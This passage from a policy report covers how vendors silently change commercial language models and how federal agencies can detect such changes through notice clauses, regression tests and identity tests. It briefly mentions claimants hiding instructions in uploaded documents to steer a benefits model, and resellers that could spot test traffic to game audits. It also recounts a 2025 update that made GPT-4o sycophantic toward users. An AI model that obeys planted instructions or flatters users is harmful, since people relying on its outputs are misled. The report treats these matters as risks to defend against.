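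This would be fairer to the reseller, but it would not give the agency more information, because the developer could still decide how much to disclose. Penalizing a reseller under strict liability for missing a change it could not see may lead it to raise its price or stop selling, and the developer would still have no duty to give notice. The Coalition makes a better suggestion elsewhere in the same comments, which is that GSA could negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those that contractors may use. The government is a much larger customer than any reseller, and the developer is the only party that always knows when it has changed its model.

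A second objection is that the requirements would create too much paperwork and expense. The Coalition complains that contractors would have to report "any known non-adherence" to the clause within 72 hours, however minor, and expects a flood of useless reports. The same could happen with change notices if contractors reported every small update to protect themselves. A contracting officer who receives forty notices a month is likely to miss the one about psychiatric records. Running two models side by side for thirty days would also use the developer's computing capacity, which the government would presumably end up paying for. GSA could limit the overlap to high-impact uses, where the cost is easier to justify.

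Vendors also worry about trade secrets. The Coalition objects to a request for the model's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", much of which only the developer has. OMB has accepted part of this argument, since M-26-04 advises agencies to avoid requiring sensitive technical data such as model weights. GSA has too. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets among the protections in the June draft. The objection is much weaker against a simple change notice. A developer can name the new version, give the date of the switch and list the kinds of input that its filters now block without revealing how it trained the model. A detailed account of its evaluation might reveal more, but the agency could agree to keep that confidential.

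Urgent fixes are the hardest case for any fixed notice period. If a vendor finds that claimants can hide instructions in an uploaded document and steer the disability model toward approval, it should not leave the flaw open for thirty days, and advance notice could help people exploit it. The June draft requires thirty days' notice only for "planned" changes, which seems to exclude emergency repairs. But if the repair makes the model no worse as far as the contractor can tell, the seven-day term does not apply either, and the agency might not be told. To close that gap, a contract could let the vendor make the repair immediately, provided it notifies the program office the same day and keeps the previous version available for testing wherever that is safe.

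## How do vendors change models in service, and how much does behaviour shift?

Vendors change models in service in five main ways, and pinning a version reliably prevents only one of them. Some of these changes have greatly altered what a model writes. But the public measurements come from general chat, arithmetic, coding and text completion. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how a vendor's change affected decisions at a federal agency.

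### Five kinds of change

The most direct way to change a model in service is to put new weights under an old name. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so replacing them replaces the model. Vendors often sell a model under a dated name, which keeps the same weights, so customers can prevent such a change by pinning the dated version. Some vendors also offer a general name that they can point to newer weights. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update on 24 November 2026 to "chat-latest", the company's name for the model that paying ChatGPT users currently get. OpenAI plans to keep updating it and recommends other models for production use. If the benefits agency's translation tool had used "chat-latest", its model would have changed that day without anyone at the agency changing the software.

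A vendor can also rewrite the system instructions, the hidden text that a product adds before each user's message. This is quick because it needs no new training. Such changes mostly affect packaged assistants, because an agency that calls a model directly normally writes its own instructions. Content filters are often separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs, so a vendor can tighten one without changing the pinned model, as in the psychiatric records example.

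Hosting changes are harder to see. A vendor can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization, so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory for the weights by three quarters, but the rounding can change which word the model picks. The vendor might also move the model to different chips or change the software that selects each word. The model's name stays the same in all these cases, and the vendor can say fairly honestly that it has not changed the model. Microsoft promises Azure cloud customers that the weights of generally available models stay fixed and that security patches "don't affect outputs", but an agency has to trust that promise or test the outputs.

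Lastly, the vendor can retire the pinned version and force its customers onto another model.

| Change | Does a pinned version prevent it? |
|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | Yes, until the version retires |
| New system instructions | No, the agency has to control the instructions itself |
| New filters | Usually not |
| Compression or other hosting changes | Only if the vendor also promises to keep the outputs the same |
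| Retirement | No, it only delays the change |

### How long a pinned version lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months' for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts both companies' models on its Bedrock service. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched there since 7 September 2026 come with six months' notice and the rest with 45 days'. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and sends a notice at least 60 days before that date.

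These notice periods are company policy, so vendors can depart from them. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice for models that appear to be generally available. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI's policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but its list of retirements gives no reason for this one. An agency that needs six months' notice should have that written into its contract.

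The date also depends on who hosts the model. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before September 2026, and Microsoft's schedule for its government cloud both give dates that differ from the developers'.

| Model | Retirement on the developer's own service | Retirement on a cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 (AWS GovCloud) |
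| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 (AWS commercial regions) |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 (Azure Government) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 (Azure Government) |

Staff who used GPT-4o through Azure Government but followed OpenAI's announcements would have expected to keep the model three and a half months longer than they did. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them rather than rely on an email.

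Vendors also handle the retirement date differently. On AWS, requests to the old model fail and the customer has to choose a new one. On Azure, Microsoft automatically moves standard deployments to a replacement. Commercial customers can choose to upgrade as soon as Microsoft names a new default version, to upgrade only at retirement, or never to upgrade, in which case the service stops working at retirement. With the first setting, the model can change well before its retirement date, usually with about two weeks' warning, according to an answer on Microsoft's support site. Customers who reserve dedicated capacity always have to move to a new model themselves.

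For a high-impact use, a failed request is arguably safer than an automatic upgrade. Caseworkers would notice at once if the translation tool stopped, but an upgraded tool could run for months on a model that nobody at the agency had tested. A stopped tool delays claims, though, so the agency would need human translators or a tested replacement ready. Some agencies may want the newest model as soon as it is available. When GSA (2025) announced a deal offering Claude for $1, it promised "continuous updates as new capabilities are released".

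Retirement can also prevent a comparison between the old model and the new one. Once AWS has announced a model's retirement, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. If staff move every letter to the new model and return a month later to rerun the old one, they may no longer have access. Staff can avoid this by continuing to send the old model a few test letters until the comparison is finished.

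The replacement may not accept the same settings either. Anthropic's newer Claude models reject any custom value for "temperature", the setting that controls randomness. An agency that tested an older Claude model at its lowest temperature could not repeat the test on a newer one under the same conditions. Anthropic suggests guiding the model with written instructions instead, but these are not an equivalent control.

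### What differs in government regions

Cloud companies run separate regions for government customers, who often have fewer models to choose from and less time to test a replacement. In Azure's commercial cloud, the replacement is available for testing about 90 days before the old model retires. In Azure Government, the overlap is about 30 days, according to Microsoft. GSA's March draft clause would have required the same 30 days for a major version. Agencies can try the replacement earlier in the commercial cloud, but the benefits agency might not be authorized to send claimants' letters there, in which case it would have to test on invented ones.

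Azure Government has some advantages for an agency that wants stability. It does not offer preview models, which can change or disappear at short notice. Microsoft also postpones a model's retirement there if the replacement arrives too late to allow 30 days of overlap, whereas commercial customers cannot get an extension.

Government and commercial customers may get different replacements for the same model. When Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it upgraded standard commercial deployments to GPT-5.1 and government ones to GPT-4.1. An agency could therefore have learned nothing about its new model from a commercial customer's report that the upgrade went well. Newer models can also retire before older ones. In Azure Government, GPT-5.1 is due to retire on 15 May 2027, five months before GPT-4.1. An agency that moved to GPT-5.1 when o3-mini retired in August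 2026 would have a little over nine months before it had to test another successor.

AWS has treated its government regions (GovCloud) more like its commercial ones. It retired Claude 3 Haiku in both GovCloud regions on the same day as in its main US commercial regions. However, its announced retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not cover GovCloud, and AWS warns that regions left out of such an announcement will not necessarily keep the model indefinitely. New models can also reach one GovCloud region before the other. AWS (2026) announced GPT-5.4 on 3 June 2026 for the western region only.

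### Studies of changed models

The best-known study of a changed commercial model, now mostly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that worked when run directly fell from 52% to 10%. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had added formatting marks around its code, which caused the answers to be counted as failures. When Chen and his colleagues removed the extra text, the June version scored 70%, higher than the March version.

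Their arithmetic test had a different flaw. The first version asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. After the researchers added numbers that were not prime, the score still fell from 84% to 51%.

A change of format can do harm at an agency. If the benefits agency's software reads "approve" or "deny" from the first line and the new model starts with a polite sentence, every claim may end up in an error queue. But a programmer can fix that in an afternoon, and it does not mean the model has become worse at judging disability. Staff who compare versions should therefore score format and substance separately.

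Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether commercial hosts had substituted or altered four of Meta's Llama models. They bought access to the models and compared the outputs with those of the original weights, which Meta publishes. The outputs differed statistically at 11 of the 31 services they tested. Compression or other hosting changes could explain the differences. The result shows that a model's name is weak evidence of what a host is running. It does not show that the 11 services were worse, because a statistical test can detect differences too small to affect a caseworker. Outsiders could not do the same comparison for GPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish those models' weights.

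Hosting faults can also affect customers who use the original developer's service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One bug sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after an unrelated change to how the company distributed traffic. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not captured the problem users were reporting. Customers were already requesting the right model by name, so pinning a version would not have helped them.

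### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest vendor account of an update that went wrong. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. Since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name.

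OpenAI's April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

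Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, looked fine, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its term for this excessive eagerness to please. It trusted the evaluation and user results over the testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

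OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore got new weights, new instructions and then the old weights within about five days. An agency that tested ChatGPT every Wednesday could have missed the whole episode. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little.

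The episode is good evidence that a vendor's own tests can miss a large change in behaviour, but much weaker evidence about government decisions. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT, did not publish a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become, and did not report any effect on the dated versions it sells to developers. A sycophantic model might well agree too readily with a claims examiner who hints that she wants to deny a claim, but confirming this would require testing on real claims.

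### Model replacements inside federal tools

The clearest federal cases of model changes came from a political order. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Agencies had six months to phase them out. The government forced these changes, but the effect on a tool was the same as when a vendor retires a model, often with far less notice.

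The State Department switched StateChat, its internal chatbot, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, as confirmed by an internal document described in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that thousands of staff use StateChat for summarizing, drafting and translation. The new model's training data ended in May 2024, whereas a source said the old one's ran to June 2025, so StateChat lost about a year of knowledge about the world. Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them. The department seems to have seen the new model as temporary, since a memo quoted in Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* begins "For now, StateChat will use GPT4.1". No results comparing the two models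 appear to be public.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed the main model in Elsa, the assistant its staff use in reviewing scientific submissions. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes a banner on an internal FDA site announcing that Google's Gemini "will become the primary model going forward". One anonymous FDA employee doubted that Gemini could analyze complex study reports as well as Claude, and said reviewers had spent a year learning to write instructions for Claude. This is only one person's opinion, but having to learn how to instruct a new model is a real drawback of switching.

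Chew and Yang (2026), in *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, explain why the FDA could not just replace Claude with Gemini in Elsa and leave the rest of the system alone. Elsa searches the agency's documents and passes relevant extracts to the language model. Its developers had tuned the search, the instructions and the rest of the system to Claude, so Chew and Yang argue that the whole system needed revalidation. They found "little public information" about the timeline, the testing plans or the standard the new version had to meet. They advise companies that submit data to the FDA, which gives them a reason to stress the risks, but the gap they describe is plausible. Reviewers had reported that Elsa invented citations when it ran on Claude. Without a measured error rate for that version, the FDA would have struggled to show whether Elsa invented more with Gemini.

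The FDA has answered concerns about validation in general terms. When it announced a later version, Elsa 4.0, it said that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", according to Hogan Lovells. This statement describes human oversight of individual outputs, not a comparison of the two models.

Either agency may have tested without leaving a public record, since OMB does not require agencies to publish retest results. Much of what staff do with these tools, such as summarizing and drafting, may also not be high-impact. Other agencies reported easier moves. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and that migration had "proceeded easily". Coding assistants are a favorable case because engineers can run the code to see whether it works.

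Some of these agencies may change models again. In August 2026, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the broader restrictions. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The Defense Department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. But according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, so a civilian agency that preferred Claude might return to it.

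Outsiders cannot count how many federal tools changed models after the order. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, a figure it called "almost certainly an undercount". Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite its 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a cybersecurity tool under the name of its supplier, Andesite AI, which accessed Claude through AWS. NASA named Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the model for two chatbots, one of which was still planned. Anthropic had retired that model on its own platforms in October 2025, so NASA's entry was already out of date when the order came, unless the agency was getting the model through a cloud company with later retirement dates.

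## How can an agency test for changes it was not told about?

An agency can keep a private set of old cases with known answers, run them through the live service on a schedule, and compare the results with those saved when it approved the model. This is a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check whether anything has become worse. It needs no access to the model, and OMB accepts querying a service as an alternative when an agency cannot inspect the code. Inexpensive statistical tests can also show, often within a day or so, that a vendor has changed something. But staff need hundreds of cases to find a small drop in accuracy, and may need thousands if the drop affects only a small group.

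Agencies have no standard procedure to follow. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops NIST held in 2025 with more than 200 participants, including staff from OMB and GSA. Participants complained that they had no monitoring standards, and they could not settle how often to monitor. The report lists these problems but doesn't tell agencies how to solve them.

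### Building the regression test

The usual way of testing software does not suit language models. It assumes that the same input will give the same output, so any difference suggests a fault. But a language model can word one correct answer in many ways, and can answer the same request differently on different days. For this reason, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argued in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that regression testing of these models needs a different idea of correctness. Staff therefore have to define what counts as an error and count errors over many cases.

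For the disability model, the agency could proceed as follows:

1. Draw several hundred recent claims at random, and add extra claims from small groups and from types that have caused trouble before.
2. Have two senior examiners decide each claim without seeing the model's recommendation, and a third settle any disagreement.
3. Send every claim to the approved version with the instructions and settings used for real claims, and save the full outputs.
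4. Send the claims to the same version again, to learn how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.
5. Write down which results will lead to an investigation and who will carry it out.
6. Rerun the claims every quarter, after any notice from the vendor, and whenever a cheaper test suggests a change.
7. Count the errors overall and in each group, and read every claim whose recommendation changed.

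The test claims should take the same route as real ones. If the agency buys through a reseller and a cloud host, a test sent directly to the developer would miss any filter or hosting change those companies made. Staff also need to weight the extra claims when they calculate the overall error rate, so that a group making up a tenth of the caseload counts for a tenth of the result.

If an agency retests only the claims that the approved version got right, staff would see a decline even if the model had not changed. The model will have got some of those claims right by luck, so it would score below 100% on a rerun.

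Participants in NIST's workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. An agency should set both the thresholds and the plan before it sees any results, because an official with a large backlog may otherwise find reasons to excuse a drop in performance. For the disability model, sensible triggers would be a statistically significant drop, overall or in a named group, and repeated denial of any claim that every examiner considered an obvious approval.

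### How many claims the test needs

Suppose the approved version agrees with the expert examiners on 94% of claims, and an unannounced update lowers this to 91%. At 10,000 claims a month, the system would make about 300 more wrong recommendations monthly.

The agency could test each version on its own random sample of claims. Chance will make the two results differ a little, because one sample may contain harder claims. By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed (the two-sided 5% level), and should detect a real fall of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power). The number of claims needed for each version is then:

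(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.09) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two agreement rates vary by chance. The agency divides by the square of the fall in agreement, so it would need about four times as many claims to detect a fall half as large.

The agency can do much better by giving both versions the same claims, because neither can then get an easier set. Suppose 5% of the claims go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, which again takes agreement from 94% to 91%. Only the claims that changed show whether the model got better or worse, so the calculation becomes:

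(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 610

More exact formulas change both answers by only a few claims. Among 610 claims, staff would expect about 31 to become wrong and 12 to become right. If the model were no worse on average, the 43 changes would split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 31 to 12 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

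The saving depends on the two versions making mostly the same mistakes. If 8% of claims became wrong and 5% became right, accuracy would still fall three points, but the agency would need about 1,130 claims. A new model is more likely than a small update to change which claims are wrong. Even then, the examiners have to decide only one set of claims instead of two.

The successor model in the earlier example, which corrected 40 mistakes and made 25 new ones, may have done better only by luck. Under the same test, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

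A quick test on sixty claims can't detect a three-point fall. Staff would expect about three claims to become wrong and one to become right, which could easily be chance. But small tests work well for finding large faults if staff choose the right cases. Sixty psychiatric claims would have been enough to expose the filter change described earlier, when agreement on such claims fell from 88% to 35%.

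A model may have become worse even if the test finds no significant fall. With 500 shared claims, the agency would miss the fall from 94% to 91% more than a quarter of the time. Before accepting a successor, it should therefore ask for evidence that rules out a fall of three points or more. If 7% of the recommendations change and the new model is equally good, about 610 claims give an 80% chance of ruling out such a fall.

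### Falls within a small group

Suppose one claimant in ten submits medical records translated from another language, and the fall from 94% to 91% affects only these claimants. With separate samples, the agency needs about 1,200 of their claims for each version. To get that many by drawing claims at random, it has to draw about 12,000 per version, more than it decides in a month.

The overall average is almost no help because it would fall only from 94% to 93.7%. The agency would need about 100,000 claims per version to detect a change that small.

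The agency should deliberately pick claims from the group. It would then need 1,200 claims to test each version, or about 610 if it tests both on the same claims. If the group files only 100 claims a month, collecting 610 would take about six months. A test on the first 100 would reliably catch only a fall in accuracy of roughly eleven points or more, assuming 2% of the claims went from wrong to right, so the agency should also have examiners check more of that group's live claims.

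### Tests of whether the model is the same

Other tests check only whether two sets of outputs come from the same model. An agency can run them without knowing the right answers, so they take much less work.

An agency could compare a model's current answers with outputs it saved at approval, using a test by Gao and colleagues, who found altered outputs at some hosts of Meta's Llama models. The test uses many answers to the same prompts, collected at two different times or from two services. It measures how much the answers differ within each set and between the sets. If the differences between the sets are clearly larger, the model has probably changed. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the agency can repeatedly shuffle all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets, and see how often the gap is as large. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each,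 the test typically had about a 77% chance of detecting changes such as compression, and it cost less than a dollar per service.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that compares a service's answers with the word probabilities of a reference model running on the tester's own computers. An agency can't use this test on commercial models such as GPT or Claude because it can't get their weights.

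Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a probability for each candidate. An agency can use these probabilities to detect changes if the service reports them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, with two among the four Azure services and none among the 19 from OpenAI. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking one service this way would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.

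*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's replies. The researchers searched for prompts on which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. At the lowest randomness setting, a model starts its reply to most prompts with the same word every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change in the model's weights makes one word more likely, and the other stops appearing. The researchers tracked 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. An agency could not use the method as designed on newer Claude models, because Anthropic does not let customers set the randomness.

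Tests of this kind also work on current models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They asked each to pick from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they pick most often. For the four models whose costs the researchers calculated, 250 requests cost at most five cents and led to the right conclusion more than 99.5% of the time. An agency that buys through a reseller could use this test to check that it gets the model it pays for. But the researchers swapped one whole model for another, so their success rate is weak evidence of how well the test would detect small updates to the same model.

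### Why a detected difference need not be harmful

These tests are so sensitive that many of the changes they find will not matter to claimants. The method based on undecided prompts could often detect a model that had been trained for one extra step on a single example, which is very unlikely to change many disability recommendations. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code and could then detect the change in how it continued passages from Wikipedia. A test can also report a change when the model is exactly the same, as Miao and colleagues found when they changed the settings around it. The probability-tracking test does not distinguish a new model from new hardware.

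Every identity test described here could also miss a harmful change. The tightened self-harm filter, for example, would block psychiatric records but probably not the letter "x" or a request to pick a color. An agency that relied on these tests alone might conclude that nothing had changed while claimants with mental illness were losing their cases.

The agency should therefore use an identity test as an alarm, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for their probability tracking, and run the regression test when the alarm goes off. It should also rerun the regression test every quarter, even if there is no alarm. If agreement with the examiners falls but the identity test finds no difference, staff should first check the vendor's filters and the agency's own software.

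### Random variation and false alarms

Staff have to know how much an unchanged model's results normally vary. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) has a good design for measuring this. It repeats a fairness audit on one dated version of GPT-4.1 with exactly the same prompts, and uses another repeat as a benchmark for how much the same model's results vary within five weeks. An agency should save several runs at approval, because with only one it could mistake ordinary variation for an update.

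An agency should also spread its tests over different hours and days. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault would at first have affected about five claims in a test of 610, too few to notice. In the worst hour it would have affected nearly 100, but only an agency testing during that hour would have seen this.

Frequent testing can produce false alarms. If an agency runs an independent test every week at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Testing ten groups each month would produce about six false alarms a year on average. After a few wasted investigations, staff may start to ignore alarms, even real ones.

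The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence of a change. In their probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only when the result was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This rule avoids most false alarms but can miss gradual changes. For 52 weekly regression tests, lowering the significance level to about 0.1% would keep the yearly risk of a false alarm near 5%, but each test would need roughly 1,300 shared claims instead of 610.

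An agency can also repeat a suspicious test before it investigates. Two independent tests at the 5% level would both give false alarms only once in 400 tries. The repeat should use different claims with their own saved outputs, because an unusually lucky first run would make every later comparison with it look bad. Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" tests, which limit the overall risk of a false alarm no matter how often someone checks the results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the idea to AI. An agency that wants to test every week should ask a statistician to set one up.

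### Leaked cases, new caseloads and late answers

The vendor may have trained its next model on the agency's test claims, even if the contract forbids it. To check for this, staff can also test each new version on fresh claims. If the new version agrees with examiners on 96% of the old claims but only 90% of similar fresh ones, staff should suspect a leak and stop trusting the old set.

A vendor or reseller could also recognize test traffic and send it to a better model. Miao and colleagues treat this as a realistic threat from dishonest resellers. The agency can make test traffic harder to recognize by mixing test claims with real ones in the same format, provided the test results never reach a claimant's file.

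The fresh claims also help the agency distinguish a change in the model from a change in the caseload. A fixed set of claims from 2026 will not include an illness that doctors first describe in 2027. If agreement stays at 94% on the fixed claims but falls to 91% on fresh ones, the model has probably stayed the same while the claims have become harder. If agreement falls on both, a change in the model is the more likely cause. When the agency changes its eligibility rules, examiners have to decide the affected old claims again, or the test will penalize a model for following the new rules.

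The agency has no trusted answer for a new claim at first. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, the correct answers for deployed AI are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Appeals reveal some errors, but they are slow, and a claimant whom the agency wrongly approved will not appeal. The examiner's decision is weak evidence of the correct answer once she has read the model's recommendation, so an expert needs to decide a sample of new claims without seeing the recommendation.

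A careful expert's decision can still be wrong. If two senior examiners disagree on 10% of the claims, a model that agrees with one of them 94% of the time may just be reproducing that examiner's habits, so the agency shouldn't report 94% agreement as 94% accuracy. This problem matters less for detecting change, because both versions are scored against the same answers.

### What the testing would cost

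Participants in NIST's workshops named cost and a shortage of qualified staff as barriers to monitoring, but Rao and colleagues give no figures. The table gives a rough estimate for the disability model, assuming that an examiner spends half an hour on each claim and that 7% of recommendations change between versions.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two examiners decide 610 claims, and a third settles the 10% on which they disagree | 640, once |
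| An analyst sets up the software | 80, once |
| Examiners read about 43 changed recommendations and 60 unchanged ones each quarter | 200 a year |
| An examiner decides 100 fresh claims each quarter without seeing the recommendation | 200 a year |
| An analyst runs the tests and checks the alarms | 100 a year |

That comes to about 1,220 hours in the first year and 500 hours, a little over a quarter of one person's time, in each later year. Reruns take fairly little staff time because software can compare the "approve" or "deny" on every claim, so examiners read only the claims that changed and a sample of the rest. The total depends heavily on the half-hour estimate. If a thick medical file takes two hours, the later years would need about 1,700 hours each. Covering one small group properly would add 610 claims at the start.

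Computing costs are small by comparison. Miao and colleagues give a list price of $2 per million tokens (word fragments) for text sent to GPT-6 Sol. At that price, sending 610 files of 50,000 tokens each would cost about $61, though federal prices may differ.

The staff time is a bigger problem for a department with many high-impact uses. At 500 hours each, the 90 uses that the Department of Veterans Affairs had deployed would take 45,000 hours a year, the work of about 25 people. The real figure should be lower, because some of those uses will rely on models that no vendor can change.

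Agencies could share identity tests, which use the same trivial prompts whatever the model is for, but regression tests have to use an agency's own cases. GSA could run identity tests on every language model on its contracts, through each cloud host, and alert all the agencies that use a model when its outputs change. Each agency would still need to check its own filters and instructions.

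## When must an agency stop using a non-compliant system?

An agency must stop using a high-impact AI tool if it has not carried out the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver or the tool is in an exempt pilot. It must also stop if it has carried out the practices but can't reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. OMB imposed both duties in M-24-10 and kept them in M-25-21. Neither memorandum settles whether a vendor's update makes a use non-compliant on the day it arrives.

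### Missing practices and unacceptable risk

| Situation | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has not carried out the minimum practices | Must "stop using the AI until they achieve compliance" | Must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" |
| The AI performs poorly | Must reduce any new risks to rights or safety | Must have a plan to discontinue its use |
| The agency can't reduce the risk enough | Must stop "as soon as is practicable" | Must "cease the use of the AI" |
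| The agency can't adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination | Must stop using the AI for decisions | No separate rule |

M-25-21 makes no exception for small failings, so a tool with an excellent record is non-compliant if its impact assessment lacks the required summary of costs. The translation tool can be fully compliant despite its 15% error rate in Vietnamese if the agency has followed the required practices. In reality, an agency would probably leave a useful tool running and add the missing cost summary within a week, but the memo requires it to stop using the tool until the summary is added.

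The rule on poor performance is much looser. It appears in M-25-21's short overview, not among the minimum practices in the appendix. Agencies "must have a plan to discontinue" high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", a standard OMB does not define. Read literally, this requires agencies to have a plan but not to follow it. OMB very likely did not intend that, since it also expects the AI to stay off until the agency has acted to achieve compliance.

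The seven required elements of the impact assessment do not include this plan, though it would fit sensibly under the reassessment element. For the disability model, the plan could state that examiners stop seeing recommendations if agreement with senior examiners falls below 85% overall or 80% on psychiatric claims. It should also name the official who gives the order and the staff who take over the claims the next morning. The IRS policy repeats a principle from Executive Order 13960 that agencies should keep mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI whose results are inconsistent with its intended use.

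An agency must stop using a non-compliant system when "proper risk mitigation is not possible". An agency can nearly always think of one more mitigation, such as having a second examiner check every denial, so it could delay stopping for a long time. M-24-10 required agencies to determine whether their mitigation "sufficiently" reduced the risk, which is a better test because it depends on results.

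M-25-21 sets no time limit for stopping. The word "safely" suggests that an agency may take the time it needs to avoid causing new harm, for example by waiting until a flood has passed before switching off a floodgate controller. OMB was more explicit in a footnote to M-24-10, which let agencies decide how to retire AI they were already using without significantly disrupting essential functions. M-25-21 also requires an agency to discontinue only the "AI functionality", so the benefits agency could turn off the model's recommendations and keep the surrounding case-management software.

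### Deadlines, extensions and pilots

Under M-24-10, if a particular use of AI could not feasibly comply by the deadline of 1 December 2024, the agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year. It had to apply before 15 October 2024, justify the delay, describe how it was limiting the risk, and explain how it would bring the use into compliance. OMB did not allow extensions to be renewed.

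In M-25-21, OMB set a new deadline of 3 April 2026 and provided no procedure for extensions. The longest extension under M-24-10 would have ended on 1 December 2025, so OMB gave every agency four months beyond that date without requiring a justification.

It was unclear whether an agency had to stop a non-compliant use during the year before the new deadline. The sentence requiring agencies to discontinue such uses has no date. But the table of actions gives agencies 365 days to implement the practices, and it would be odd to make them switch off existing tools before then for lacking those practices. Since the deadline passed, an agency with a non-compliant tool has had to fix it, stop using it, obtain a waiver, or show that the use is not high-impact. FedScoop found that some agencies had reclassified uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage.

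M-25-21 also exempts pilots of a "proposed AI use case" from the minimum practices, on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
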